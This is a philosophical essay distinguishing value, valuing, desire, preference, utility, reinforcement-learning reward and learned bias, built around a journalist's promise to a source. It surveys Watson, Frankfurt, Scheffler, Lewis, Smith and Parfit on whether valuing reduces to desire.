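# Value, Desire, Reward, Utility and Learned Bias: How They Differ and Why Equating Them Is Held to Fail

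## The five notions and what it means to equate them

People use the notions of value, desire, utility, reward and learned bias to explain, and sometimes to judge, what an agent does. An agent here is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a chess program. Moral philosophers write mostly about value and desire, economists and decision theorists about utility, neuroscientists and computer scientists about reward, and psychologists about bias. Writers in one field borrow these words from another and change their meaning. Many writers also equate two or more of the notions. They hold, for instance, that to value something is to desire it, or that a person's values amount to her utility function.

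If values, desires and the other notions all reduce to some quantity that an agent acts to increase, then a theory of agents only needs to identify that quantity. Promises are the obvious problem for such a theory, because a person who has made a promise seems bound to keep it whether or not keeping it gets her more of anything.

Suppose a reporter promises a source never to name him. He gives her documents, and the story runs. Months later, her publisher offers her a bonus to name him in print. She could use the money, she has come to dislike the source, and nobody else heard her promise.

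### Three uses of "value"

In its plainest use, value is the worth of a thing, or what makes the thing good. Someone who calls the secrecy of sources valuable is talking about the secrecy, not her feelings about it. Philosophers disagree about what gives things their worth. Some say it comes from people's attitudes, but even on that view the worth belongs to the thing.

Valuing is the attitude of holding something to be worth caring about and treating it as a source of reasons. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) sets out a fuller account by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler and disputes part of it. On Scheffler's account, someone who values going to the opera believes it is good or worthy. She is open to feelings about it, such as disappointment when bad weather stops a performance, and experiences them as appropriate. She also tends to treat facts about opera as reasons when she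 decides what to do.

A person can judge a thing valuable without valuing it. In an example Kubala borrows from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, someone judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no emotional investment in them. Kubala also argues that a person can value something they believe has no worth. A man who thinks professional football worthless gets caught up in a tournament, follows the players, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. He finds his disappointment fitting, but when asked, he still says football is not a worthy pursuit. If Kubala is right, valuing a thing usually comes with the belief that it has worth but doesn't require that belief.

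A person's values, in the plural, are the things she values in a settled way, such as honesty or loyalty. They describe the person, and they can be mistaken. A gangster may value loyalty to his gang, but that doesn't mean the gang deserves it.

### Desire, preference and utility

A desire is a state that inclines an agent towards something, whether or not the agent thinks it good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with a woman who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, enjoys the thought of it, feels the lack of it, keeps thinking about it, and believes it would be good. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects is essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998) points out in *Desire* that such a theory defines desire by the role it plays alongside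 belief, so no particular feeling is required. Both a craving for gin and a calm wish to renew one's passport count as desires.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. A person can want two things and prefer one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preference as an agent's own comparative evaluation, which distinguishes "she prefers X to Y" from "X is better than Y". In everyday speech, "preference" is used more loosely for a choice, a liking or a judgment. These can conflict, as when the reporter likes the thought of the bonus better but judges silence better and chooses it.

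Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they said that people prefer whatever yields more of it. In the modern notion, preferences come first, and a utility function represents them by assigning numbers to outcomes. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented this way. If all we know is that the reporter ranks silence above naming her source, we can assign 1 to silence and 0 to naming, or equally well 50 and 3.

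### Reward and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the cycle that most reinforcement learning methods share. The agent observes the state of its environment, meaning the situation it faces, and takes an action. It then observes the next state and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent uses these rewards to improve its policy, the rule by which it selects an action in each state.

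Reward, in this sense, is a scalar signal used to update what an agent does. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas explains that the researcher designs the reward to tell an artificial agent what to achieve. No researcher designs an animal's reward. Neuroscientists also describe reward in the brain as a teaching signal, but they still disagree about where that signal comes from.

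Most agents in this field do not simply go for the largest immediate reward. They estimate a value function, which gives the reward that the agent can expect to collect from a state onwards if it follows a certain policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as an expected sum. For a starting state s₀ and a policy π,

Vπ(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ) ],

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E is the average over the ways in which events might unfold under π. Many treatments, including Haas's, also discount later rewards so that they count for less.

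Haas uses coffee to illustrate the difference between reward and expected value. Grinding the beans is not rewarding in itself, but it has high expected value because it leads to drinking the coffee. If, to use invented numbers, grinding earns a reward of −1 and drinking earns 10, the starting state has a value of 9 under a policy of grinding, brewing and drinking, but −1 under a policy of stopping after grinding. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the value of a state always depends on the policy too.

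None of this concerns worth, since a program that sends fraudulent e-mail can have an excellent value function. But the vocabulary is easy to confuse. Murphy introduces the goal of maximising expected total reward under the heading of the "maximum expected utility principle" and describes the reward function as measuring the value of an action, linking reward, value and utility within a few lines.

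### Learned bias, and the reporter's case

A learned bias is an acquired tendency to favour or disfavour something, where the tendency does not depend on reasons the agent would accept for it. Kubala mentions implicit bias as an example of a belief that a person acquires passively and does not consciously endorse. Habits are similar. Haas describes a habit-based system in humans and other animals that selects actions by their past results, as when someone presses a button because pressing it has been rewarded. But a habit need not be a bias, since the person may have good reasons for it and readily give them.

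| Notion | What it picks out in the reporter's case |
|---|---|
| Value | The worth of the source's safety and of a press in which people can confide; also the worth of the money |
| Valuing | Her caring about her word, and treating "I promised" as a reason against naming him |
| Her values | Honesty, loyalty to sources, and whatever else she has long held to be worth caring about |
| Desire | The pull of the money, and perhaps a wish to see the man embarrassed |
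| Preference | Her ranking of silence above naming him with the bonus, or the reverse |
| Utility function | Any numbers that put the option she ranks higher above the other |
| Reward | The bonus, in everyday speech; in the technical sense, whatever signal changes how she will act next time |
| Learned bias | A readiness, picked up over the years, to protect sources who talk as she does and expose those who do not |

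If she keeps quiet, it could be because she values the promise, because she wants other sources to think well of her, or, if the man has her accent, because of the bias. We cannot tell which from her silence alone.

A programmer could also model her as a reinforcement learner. The state is that the story has run and the offer is open, and the actions are to name him or stay silent. If the programmer gives a reward of 1 for the bonus and 0 for everything else, the best policy is to name him. If the programmer then adds −5 for breaking a promise, the best policy is to stay silent. The second model matches what a faithful reporter does. The dispute about maximisers is mainly about whether such a model captures her being bound by the promise or only penalises breaking it.

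### Four claims that "X is Y" can make

Some people who equate two of these notions mean that the two words have the same meaning, so nobody who understands both could accept that one applies but doubt that the other does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining "preference" in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, which would make such a claim true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, economists have largely declined to follow him.

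A reduction, by contrast, claims that one thing consists in the other, whatever people mean by the words. Water consists of H₂O, though people could talk about water before anyone had heard of hydrogen. Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly use this comparison for desire, writing in a passage Haas quotes that "states of the reward system are the unfamiliar essence of desire". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire observes that nobody acquires the idea of desire by learning about reward-based learning. That is a good objection to a claim about meaning, but Schroeder and Arpaly can accept it and keep their reduction.

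The representational claim, that one can describe an agent as if X were Y, is weaker. Haas notes that neoclassical economists treat people as if they maximised an internal value function, without taking a view on whether they have one, whereas neuroeconomists, who study choice through the brain, hold that the brain really does assign values to the options. The statement that people maximise value is therefore a hypothesis about the brain only in neuroeconomics.

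Finally, Y may be evidence of X, as smoke is of fire. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." But people can want something without trying to get it. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a mango, but there are none in the house and she cannot be bothered to go shopping. Trying is still usually good evidence of wanting, and neuroeconomists depend on this kind of evidence when they infer from a participant's choices how much each option is worth to her.

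These claims depend on different facts, so refuting one generally doesn't refute the others. A claim about meaning depends on what competent speakers understand, a reduction on what the thing turns out to be, a representation on whether a pattern fits, and a claim about evidence on how reliably two things go together. A real case of X without Y, such as Janet's, does count against both sameness of meaning and reduction, though it does little to weaken a claim about evidence. Representation can also fail on its own. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent her preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than itself, but her swaps are still evidence of what she wants.

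One can easily argue for one of these claims and conclude another. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares reinforcement learning with hedonistic act utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, counting everyone's. Both select acts by the expected total of some signal, and Roff calls one "merely the mathematical representation of the logic of the other". From this Roff infers that a system built on reinforcement learning will reason about other agents through an act-utilitarian morality. The shared form supports the claim about representation, but it is not enough to support the inference about moral reasoning. Utilitarianism is not egoistic, as Roff grants, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises only its own reward, and its designer can give that reward for winning at chess as easily as for anyone's pleasure.

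### The marks of normative commitment

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude, as opposed to one that merely moves the agent. A normative commitment is taking oneself to be bound by a standard, so that departing from it counts as a failure even when one wants to depart. The reporter has one if she regards her promise in this way. (Whether the promise really binds her is a separate question; it might bind a reporter who never gave it another thought.)

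Commitments of this kind usually have three features. They supply reasons, so "I promised" counts, for her, against naming the man, even if she has nothing to gain from silence. They can be violated. If she names him, she must herself count it as a wrong, whereas if she wants tea and gets coffee, a desire goes unsatisfied but nobody need be at fault. They also outlast inclination. On a morning when she badly wants the money and cannot stand the man, she is as committed as before.

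They are also open to revision for the right kind of reason. If the source releases her from the promise, or she learns that his documents were forged to get somebody killed, she has grounds to reconsider whether she is bound by it. A larger bonus gives her more to gain by breaking the promise but has no bearing on whether it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* makes the related point that an incentive for desiring something does not show the thing to be desirable. If the publisher paid her to stop caring about her word, she might have reason to try to stop, but the payment would not change what her word is worth.

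Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume question whether any of this requires more than desire. They hold that belief alone moves nobody and that every act depends on something the agent wants. They can explain much of the reporter's conduct by a strong desire to keep her word that persists as her moods change, and perhaps a further desire to remain the sort of person who has it. Opponents such as John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon reply that a judgment about what is good, or about what one has reason to do, can move a person without any prior desire. Violation is the hardest of the marks for Humeans to explain, because they have to show why the reporter would consider it wrong to act against her desire to keep her word, but only a loss to act against her desire for the money.

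## Valuing and desiring

Whether the Humean explanation of the reporter's silence is complete depends partly on whether valuing honesty is a way of desiring it. Many writers have assumed that it is. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry held that anything someone takes an interest in thereby has value, and he counted any liking, desire or seeking as an interest. Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) quotes Perry as an example of a common mistake, and is still the usual starting point for distinguishing valuing from desiring.

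The argument's three premises are that a person can desire something she does not value, that she can value something she does not currently desire, and that only what she values gives her a standpoint from which to justify her actions.

If people can desire things without valuing them, desiring something is not enough for valuing it. But valuing could still be a special kind of desiring, as a square is a special kind of rectangle. To rule that out, one would need an example of someone who values something without desiring it at all.

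### Desiring what one does not value

Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Both desire to do something they do not value. Watson argues that the mother gives the drowning no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. In the decision-theoretic terms he uses, a deliberating agent gives each possible outcome an initial number and weights it by its probability, and the mother would not give the drowning even a small positive number.

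These urges pass quickly, but a person can reject a lasting desire just as completely. A man who believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work sees nothing good in acting on them, so he thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. Someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him does lose something, because he gives sex some weight but decides that celibacy has more in its favour.

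Watson agrees that the unpleasantness of frustration gives a person a reason to act on a desire, but only a reason to get rid of it, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that as well as satisfying it would. This answers the possible objection that every desire gives the person who has it some reason to satisfy it.

Desires like these can also come from upbringing. Watson imagines a man whose upbringing has made him averse to divorce, though he sees no justification for staying married. Watson classes this aversion with hunger and anger because it does not depend on anything the man now judges. It can still look like one of his values, since he may say "divorce is wicked" and feel guilty about leaving.

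The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who has an urge to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or news, and he isn't trying to escape the silence. If a desire is a disposition to act, as one theory holds, then he desires the radios to be on. But he sees nothing good about having them on, and Quinn concluded that a disposition to act doesn't by itself give a person a reason to act.

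The radio case can also support the opposite side. If the man's urge is so alien, perhaps ordinary desires contain something that it lacks. In *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, Hawkins says that when people act on ordinary desires, their actions make sense to them, whereas an urge of the kind Quinn describes feels mechanical. She thinks this is because an ordinary desire presents its object as good.

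This is a version of the guise of the good thesis. Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* defines it as the view that whenever we act intentionally, we take what we are doing to be good. Many supporters extend the thesis to every desire. If they are right, the mother sees something good in drowning her child, and it is less obvious that she doesn't value doing so.

Seeing something as good could mean believing that it is. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory defends a similar theory, on which to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. The theory explains why desires respond to evidence. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China works out whether she wants it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Gregory wanted to see *The King's Speech* because reviewers and friends had praised it, even though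 the trailer looked excruciatingly dull to him.

Gregory answers the objection that hunger just comes over us by separating the feeling of hunger, which is not a belief, from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry but not want to eat, and a guest who isn't hungry may want to eat out of politeness. A harder case is the heroin addict who craves the drug but believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that her desire may be weak but motivate her far more than it should, or that a primitive drive, which is not a desire, may compel her. Both may be true of real addicts.

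Gregory could likewise say that the mother in the bathroom has a drive to drown the child but no desire to. But Watson uses "desire" for almost anything that can explain an intentional act, and in that sense the mother clearly has the desire. If defenders of the guise of the good reclassify every awkward case as a drive, they are partly arguing about which states to call desires.

Hawkins accepts that the mother wants to drown her child but denies that she believes doing so would be good. If the mother believed both that it would be good and that it would be bad, she would be contradicting herself, but she is only tempted. If she believed only that relief from the crying would be good, she would want relief, but she wants to drown the child. Hawkins starts from a comparison with perception, in which a stick can look bent in water to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, drowning the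 child feels to the mother for a moment like the thing to do, though she never believes that it is good.

Toddlers are a problem for both theories. David Velleman pointed out in 1992 that they want things before they have the concept of good, so it is hard to see how their desires could present anything as good. Hawkins answers that an impression of goodness does not require the concept. A small child can feel that drinking is a fitting response to juice, just as infants look surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another, although they have no developed concept of an object. She admits that her theory needs more empirical work. Gregory, who thinks desire requires a belief, has to say either that toddlers and animals have a minimal grasp of reasons or that they have drives but no desires.

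Velleman also thought the thesis made people seem duller than they are. The agent in much of the philosophy of action "is, let's face it, a square," he wrote, because he does nothing intentionally without seeing some value in it. Some people seem to want things precisely because they are bad. Velleman's example is Satan, and the philosopher Michael Stocker's is a person who, in a fit of guilt, wants his own life to go worse. Gregory replies that Satan believes he has reasons to do bad things and that the guilty man believes he has reasons to harm himself. This reply saves the theory about reasons but drops the claim that people desire only what they think good.

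Even if some version of the guise of the good is true, people can still desire what they do not value. On Hawkins's version, the mother rejects her impression, so she doesn't treat the drowning as worth caring about. Gregory's version poses a bigger problem for the premise, but believing that one has some reason to do something is still much less than valuing it. The reporter can believe that the bonus gives her a reason to name her source even if she has no settled concern for money.

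### Valuing what one does not desire

People seem able to go on valuing something without having the matching desire. A man who sinks into a depression may still value his friendships but feel no wish to see anybody. A nurse at the end of a double shift may still value her patients' comfort but want only to sleep.

Gregory would reply that they have the desires but lack the motivation. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but does not always do so. His example is Sally, a smoker who knows that she has very good reasons to quit but goes on smoking. If asked, she would surely say that she would prefer to stop, but she cannot get herself to act on what she wants. The depressed man might likewise say that he would prefer to be with his friends, though he feels no pull towards them.

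Watson cannot easily deny this, because he holds that to value something is partly to want it "in the appropriate circumstances". He writes that if a person never felt any inclination to act on one of her supposed values, that would count against her having it. Depression and exhaustion are presumably not appropriate circumstances, so the man could go on valuing his friends throughout a long illness. But if a desire is a disposition, his desire to see them could last just as long, in the way that a student still wants to finish her degree while she is asleep.

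The premise therefore holds if desire means a felt pull or an active motive, but it can be rejected if desire means a standing disposition. The person who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no investment in them does not support the premise, because she does not value them either. Kubala explains that such cases are common because a person can in principle judge any number of things valuable, but valuing takes feeling and motivation, and people have limited time and capacity for both. If valuing always involves some standing desire, it might after all consist of desires of a particular kind.

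### The standpoint for justifying acts

For Watson, valuing and desiring differ mainly in what they contribute to justification. On his account, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together with her beliefs about the facts, they yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. Watson calls these values her valuational system, and he uses the term motivational system for whatever moves her to act. The two systems largely overlap in most people, but they differ in a kleptomaniac because his urge to steal operates regardless of what he judges worth doing.

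A person's values also make up the standpoint from which she judges the world. The reporter can disown her wish to see the source embarrassed, because she judges it petty, and her standpoint stays the same. She can disown loyalty too, but only by relying on something else she values, perhaps fairness to her readers. If she tried to disown all her values at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge them.

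People sometimes justify an act by citing only a desire. In one of Hawkins's examples, a woman at work sees that it is a beautiful spring afternoon, wants to go for a walk, and goes. If someone asks why, she may end up saying only that it seemed like a good thing to do. Watson can accommodate this case, since he accepts that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. We value dinner because food appeals to us, and most of us would be sorry to lose our hunger and live on tasteless capsules. The woman probably values following a whim on a free afternoon, but she would not say she values following a sudden urge to break the window.

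Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, doubts that a standpoint of this kind is enough to justify anything. Watson says that a person's values define a defensible life, but calling an end defensible does not make it so. Unless he explains what makes an end defensible, and to whom, even a life spent howling at the moon could qualify. The objection is good, but it only limits the premise. Watson has described how a person justifies her acts by her own standards, which even a gangster can do, and whether those justifications are good is a separate question.

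Watson himself later found a more serious difficulty. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), quoted by Kubala, he wrote that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", and that judging something good has no invariable connection with motivation. He also allowed that people sometimes act wholeheartedly on what they do not judge best. Someone might go climbing because it thrills him, knowing that he could spend the weekend better, and have no regrets. He stands behind his choice and has not been overpowered by an urge.

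The climber is still quite unlike the kleptomaniac, so Watson was right to distinguish endorsing an act from giving in to an urge. But he could no longer explain the difference by the person's judgment about what is best. One alternative is to explain it by how the person's desires relate to one another.

### Building valuing out of desires

Harry Frankfurt proposed an account of this sort in 1971. He pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. His best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, whether or not he still likes it, but he also wants this desire not to make him act. In Frankfurt's terms, a person's will is the desire that actually makes her act, and a second-order volition is her desire that a certain desire be her will. The unwilling addict acts against his second-order volition each time he takes the drug. Frankfurt uses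 the word "wanton" for a creature that has no second-order volitions and so does not care which of its desires makes it act.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Scanlon (2002) explains in *Reasons and Passions* that Frankfurt holds this addict morally responsible for taking the drug but denies that he has free will, because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

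The case of the addicts suggests a simple theory, that a person values something when she desires it and wants that desire to be effective. This should appeal to Humeans, because it explains valuing using only desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith say in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that some philosophers have drawn a theory of valuing from Frankfurt's account, although Frankfurt has argued that it cannot be used in this way. David Lewis made a similar proposal, that valuing is desiring to desire.

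Watson objects that a higher-order desire is just one more desire. The unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants that craving not to determine what he does. The second desire is about the first, but that does not explain why we should treat it as the addict's own view. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He says a person can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with one of her desires, so that no question remains at any higher level. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher. If the decisive commitment is what matters, ranking desires into orders is unnecessary, since a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

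Watson thinks that people usually deliberate by asking what to do rather than by first inspecting their desires. The reporter asks whether to name the man, and she may come to value silence only when she thinks about what exposure would do to him. Her decision about the promise will then also make her want not to be swayed by her desire for the money.

In later work Frankfurt required that the person be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher order. Sayre-McCord and Smith report that many critics find this insufficient, because a desire may go unopposed for arbitrary reasons. They add that an alcoholic may sincerely want her desire to drink to have no effect, yet that desire may be so central to who she is that she could not honestly deny it. They propose that a desire is a person's own, in one important sense, if it is stable over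 time and under reflection. This fits the alcoholic, but it also means that a desire can be a person's own even if she does not value what it is for.

Michael Bratman keeps the hierarchy but puts a policy at the top. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his account, a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as providing reasons, and he uses the same idea to explain valuing. Such a policy is a general intention about how to deliberate. An ex-smoker might still crave cigarettes but have a policy of giving the craving no weight as a reason to smoke. Unlike a wish, this policy commits her to a way of thinking and helps organise her conduct over months or years. Bratman can therefore explain better than Frankfurt why a higher-order attitude should have any authority. A person can also have such a policy without judging it to be the best one, so Bratman can make sense of the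 climber.

Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a policy can make a desire someone's own without a belief to support it. If a woman has a policy of treating her desire for revenge as a reason, but believes that it is no reason at all, they see little sense in which the policy makes the desire her own. But if nobody could have the policy without believing that the desire provides reasons, then Bratman has brought back the evaluative judgment he was trying to do without.

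The objection suggests that valuing requires some belief about reasons or worth, though not a judgment about what is best. The climber meets this requirement because he believes that there is something to be said for climbing. A Humean cannot build such a belief out of desires. Gregory could, because he thinks that desires are beliefs about reasons, but his reduction would make valuing a kind of belief, which is not the result Humeans wanted.

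### Scheffler's composite account

Samuel Scheffler told Richard Marshall, in the interview *death afterlife justice and value*, that valuing is a syndrome of attitudes and dispositions, and so cannot be treated as simply a kind of desiring or believing. Its parts are those in the earlier example of the opera-goer: a belief in the thing's worth, feelings about it that seem appropriate, and a readiness to see reasons in it. Scheffler calls these reasons pro tanto, meaning that they count for something but other reasons may outweigh them. Kubala notes that requiring the feelings to seem appropriate excludes an opera-goer who is embarrassed by his own tears.

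Scheffler can explain why the mother does not value drowning her child, since she believes it would be terrible and the urge horrifies her. He can also explain the climber, because he requires only a belief that climbing is good or worthy, and someone can believe this while thinking something else would be better. The depressed man still believes his friendships are worthwhile, and he presumably remains susceptible to feelings about them, much as a sedated passenger may still be afraid of flying.

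Scanlon describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter. But they do not occur to him spontaneously when he makes plans with other people, so he reminds himself to consider them before committing himself. His judgment and his policy are both in order, yet his wife could reasonably regret that he needs the reminders. On Scheffler's account, the husband's valuing is incomplete because he lacks some of the feelings and the readiness to notice reasons that usually come with valuing.

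If Kubala's football fan really values the sport, he is a counterexample to the belief requirement. One reply is that he is at least disposed to believe in football's worth, but the only evidence for that would be his new feelings and habits. A defender of Scheffler could also say that the fan values the excitement of the tournament and not football itself, though his frustration and disappointment are about the matches and their results.

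Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, holds that valuing a thing differs from merely believing it valuable because someone who values it has reasons concerning it that not everybody shares. Accounts like Scheffler's hold instead that the difference is emotional vulnerability. Na'aman gives the example of Ness-Ziona, the Israeli town where he grew up, where suburbs have replaced the orchards. Anyone might think that a pity, but he has reason to lament it as the particular person he is. He has a reason for valuing the town because it is his home. Because he already values it, the loss of the orchards gives him what he calls a reason of valuing.

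These reasons can conflict. A person may have good reason to give up a vocation or a friendship and still fail the work or the friend by doing so. Na'aman calls this "a warranted failure, but a failure nonetheless." Giving up a desire as such involves no similar failure, so someone who stops wanting a cigarette with good reason has not failed the cigarette.

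## Whether things are valuable because they are desired

Scheffler holds that valuing a thing partly consists in believing it has worth, but this doesn't explain what worth is. People may want friends because they recognise that friendship is worth having, or friendship may be worth having only because people want it. Socrates raises a question of the same form in Plato's *Euthyphro* when he asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

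Philosophers who think things are valuable because they are desired have to explain how anyone could desire the wrong things. Those who think value does not depend on desire have to explain what value is and why discovering it should move anyone to act.

### The case for starting from desire

One route to a desire-based theory of value starts from hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good. Drinking beer and solving a crossword are both pleasant, but they hardly feel alike. Some hedonists reply that both have a quality of pleasantness, much as different sounds all have some loudness. Others define pleasures as the sensations people want just for how they feel. As *Value Theory* (2014) points out, this definition seems to lead from hedonism to the theory that the good is whatever people desire. If wanting a sensation can make it good, wanting a happy marriage or the truth about one's ancestors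 might make those good too.

The philosopher Michael Smith gives another argument, based on motivation, in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). People deliberate in order to act. If someone could conclude that an option was desirable and coherently add that she didn't care whether her acts were desirable, it would be hard to explain how deliberation ever leads anyone to act. This is easier to explain if being desirable is itself a matter of what people would desire.

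Smith also discusses a challenge from Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person, even if they have no interest in doing so. But someone can know this rule, ignore it, and be fully rational. Smith therefore has to show that value judgments differ from judgments about etiquette because someone who judges something good but isn't moved at all is to that extent irrational. He thinks people are irrational in this way when depression or exhaustion stops them from wanting what they judge good.

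The simplest desire-based theory holds that anything a person desires is good. It implies that when the mother in Watson's example wants to drown her child, drowning the child is good to some degree. More careful theories count only some desires, or the desires people would have in better conditions.

### Lewis's theory

The American philosopher David Lewis contributed the best-known theory of this kind to the 1989 symposium. In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper, Lewis (1999) proposes that, roughly, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To turn this outline into a theory, he has to say what valuing is, which things are of the right category, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the statement is true by definition.

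Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. Watson's objection to Frankfurt's account of second-order desires also applies to Lewis's view, but it is less serious there because Lewis doesn't think anyone's present second-order desires determine what is valuable.

For Lewis, the relevant desires are those we would have under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Someone who wonders whether a monastic life has value would have to imagine it in detail, including the cold mornings, the long silences and the company of the same few people until he dies. If he would then want to want such a life, that counts towards its being a value. He need not be calm, clever or kind, except so far as those qualities help him imagine it.

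The right category consists of things a person can desire. Lewis thought every desire could be understood as a desire about oneself, such as a desire to be brave or to live in a world where many people are brave.

Nolan explains that who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If all human beings would come to want to want the same things, a speaker can talk about value on behalf of everybody. Otherwise, she can speak only for a smaller population, or in the extreme case only for herself.

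Lewis offers the theory as a definition of value, although competent speakers may need a lot of argument to see that it is correct. The theory is naturalistic, meaning that it reduces facts about value to facts about human psychology and requires nothing else to exist.

Suppose that one morning the reporter cares only about the bonus. She doesn't want to keep her promise, and she doesn't wish she wanted to. But if she vividly imagined what exposure would do to the man, and what it would be like to be someone nobody could confide in, she would want to care about keeping her word. If the rest of us are like her, then keeping one's word is a value. So she and everyone else can be wrong about what is valuable if none of us has imagined it well enough.

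Lewis's theory is harder to accept where people's dispositions differ. Two peoples might both imagine solitude and company as fully as anyone can, yet one might want to want solitude and the other company. On the theory, solitude would then be a value for the first people but not for the second, and neither would be mistaken. Lewis denies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but he admits that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it.

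A defender of the theory could respond by tying the word "value" to the dispositions we actually have, so that kindness would remain a value even in a world where everyone was disposed to want to be cruel. But people in that world could tie the word to their own dispositions and call cruelty a value, and the theory gives us no reason to prefer our usage to theirs.

Nolan raises a different difficulty, about duties. Lewis rejected consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the best outcome, as an account of everyday ethics. His theory of value explains why a person would be moved to pursue what is valuable, but not why she would obey a duty that stops her from bringing about more of it, such as a duty not to break one promise even if doing so would ensure that others keep five.

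In letters to Philip Pettit in 1991, Lewis distinguished between pursuing a value by trying to have it oneself and promoting it by trying to make it common. The reporter might want to be a person who keeps her word, or she might want as many kept promises in the world as possible. Only the first desire gives her a motive to keep her own promise if doing so means that five others are broken. Lewis treated having clean hands as another value that a person can pursue or promote. Nolan tentatively concludes from this that Lewis was a consequentialist after all, but one who thought different people have different goods to bring about.

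### Smith's theory

Smith also explains value by desires under ideal conditions, but for him the ideal condition is full rationality. According to *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value* (Smith, 2004), someone who judges a thing desirable in certain circumstances believes that she would want it to happen in those circumstances if nothing in her state of mind were open to rational criticism.

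The ideal self is an adviser rather than a model to copy. Watson's squash player has an urge to hit his opponent. His fully rational self would have no such urge and might walk over to shake hands, but if the actual man walks over, he may lose control. He should do what his rational self would advise given his actual temper, which is presumably to leave the court.

*Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) summarizes what Smith's 1994 book *The Moral Problem* required for freedom from criticism. The person's beliefs about how to get what she wants must contain no ignorance or error. Her desires for means must be appropriately strong, given the strength of her desires for ends and her confidence that the means will work. She must want anything she would want for its own sake if she vividly imagined it. Her basic desires must also be suitably general and form a coherent and unified set.

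Even people who met all these conditions might still want very different things. Smith therefore added that a thing is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires are free from such criticism would converge on wanting it. This rules out the relativism that Lewis accepted, but it also means that nothing is desirable if fully rational people would not converge on anything. Lewis would say that the lovers of solitude and the lovers of company have different values, but Smith would have to say either that one group isn't fully rational or that neither solitude nor company is desirable. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for theories of this kind.

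Smith now considers his 1994 approach a dead end because it gave the wrong answer about when basic desires are open to criticism. He still defends a similar theory of value, but he tries to derive it from what it takes to be an agent, someone who can know the world and satisfy her desires in it.

### Agony and future Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that theories of this kind fail however much they idealise desires. His *Rationality and Reasons* distinguishes two desire-based theories of reasons. According to one, a person has a reason to do something if it might help to fulfil a desire she has now. According to the other, she has a reason if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and deliberating. Parfit holds instead that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, and that desires never provide any.

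Parfit admits that the theories usually agree about which desires we have reason to fulfil, since most of what we want is worth having. A desire can also matter indirectly, because fulfilling it would be pleasant or leaving it unfulfilled would be distracting. But then the pleasure or the distraction gives us the reason. The deeper disagreement is about reasons for having the desires, which he thinks desire-based theories cannot recognise.

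Parfit's main example, in *On What Matters* (2011), is agony. He describes someone who knows that he faces a period of agony and, even after ideal deliberation, has no desire to avoid it. The agony would not interfere with anything else this person wants. A desire-based theory seems to imply that he has no reason to want to avoid the agony, which Parfit considers plainly false.

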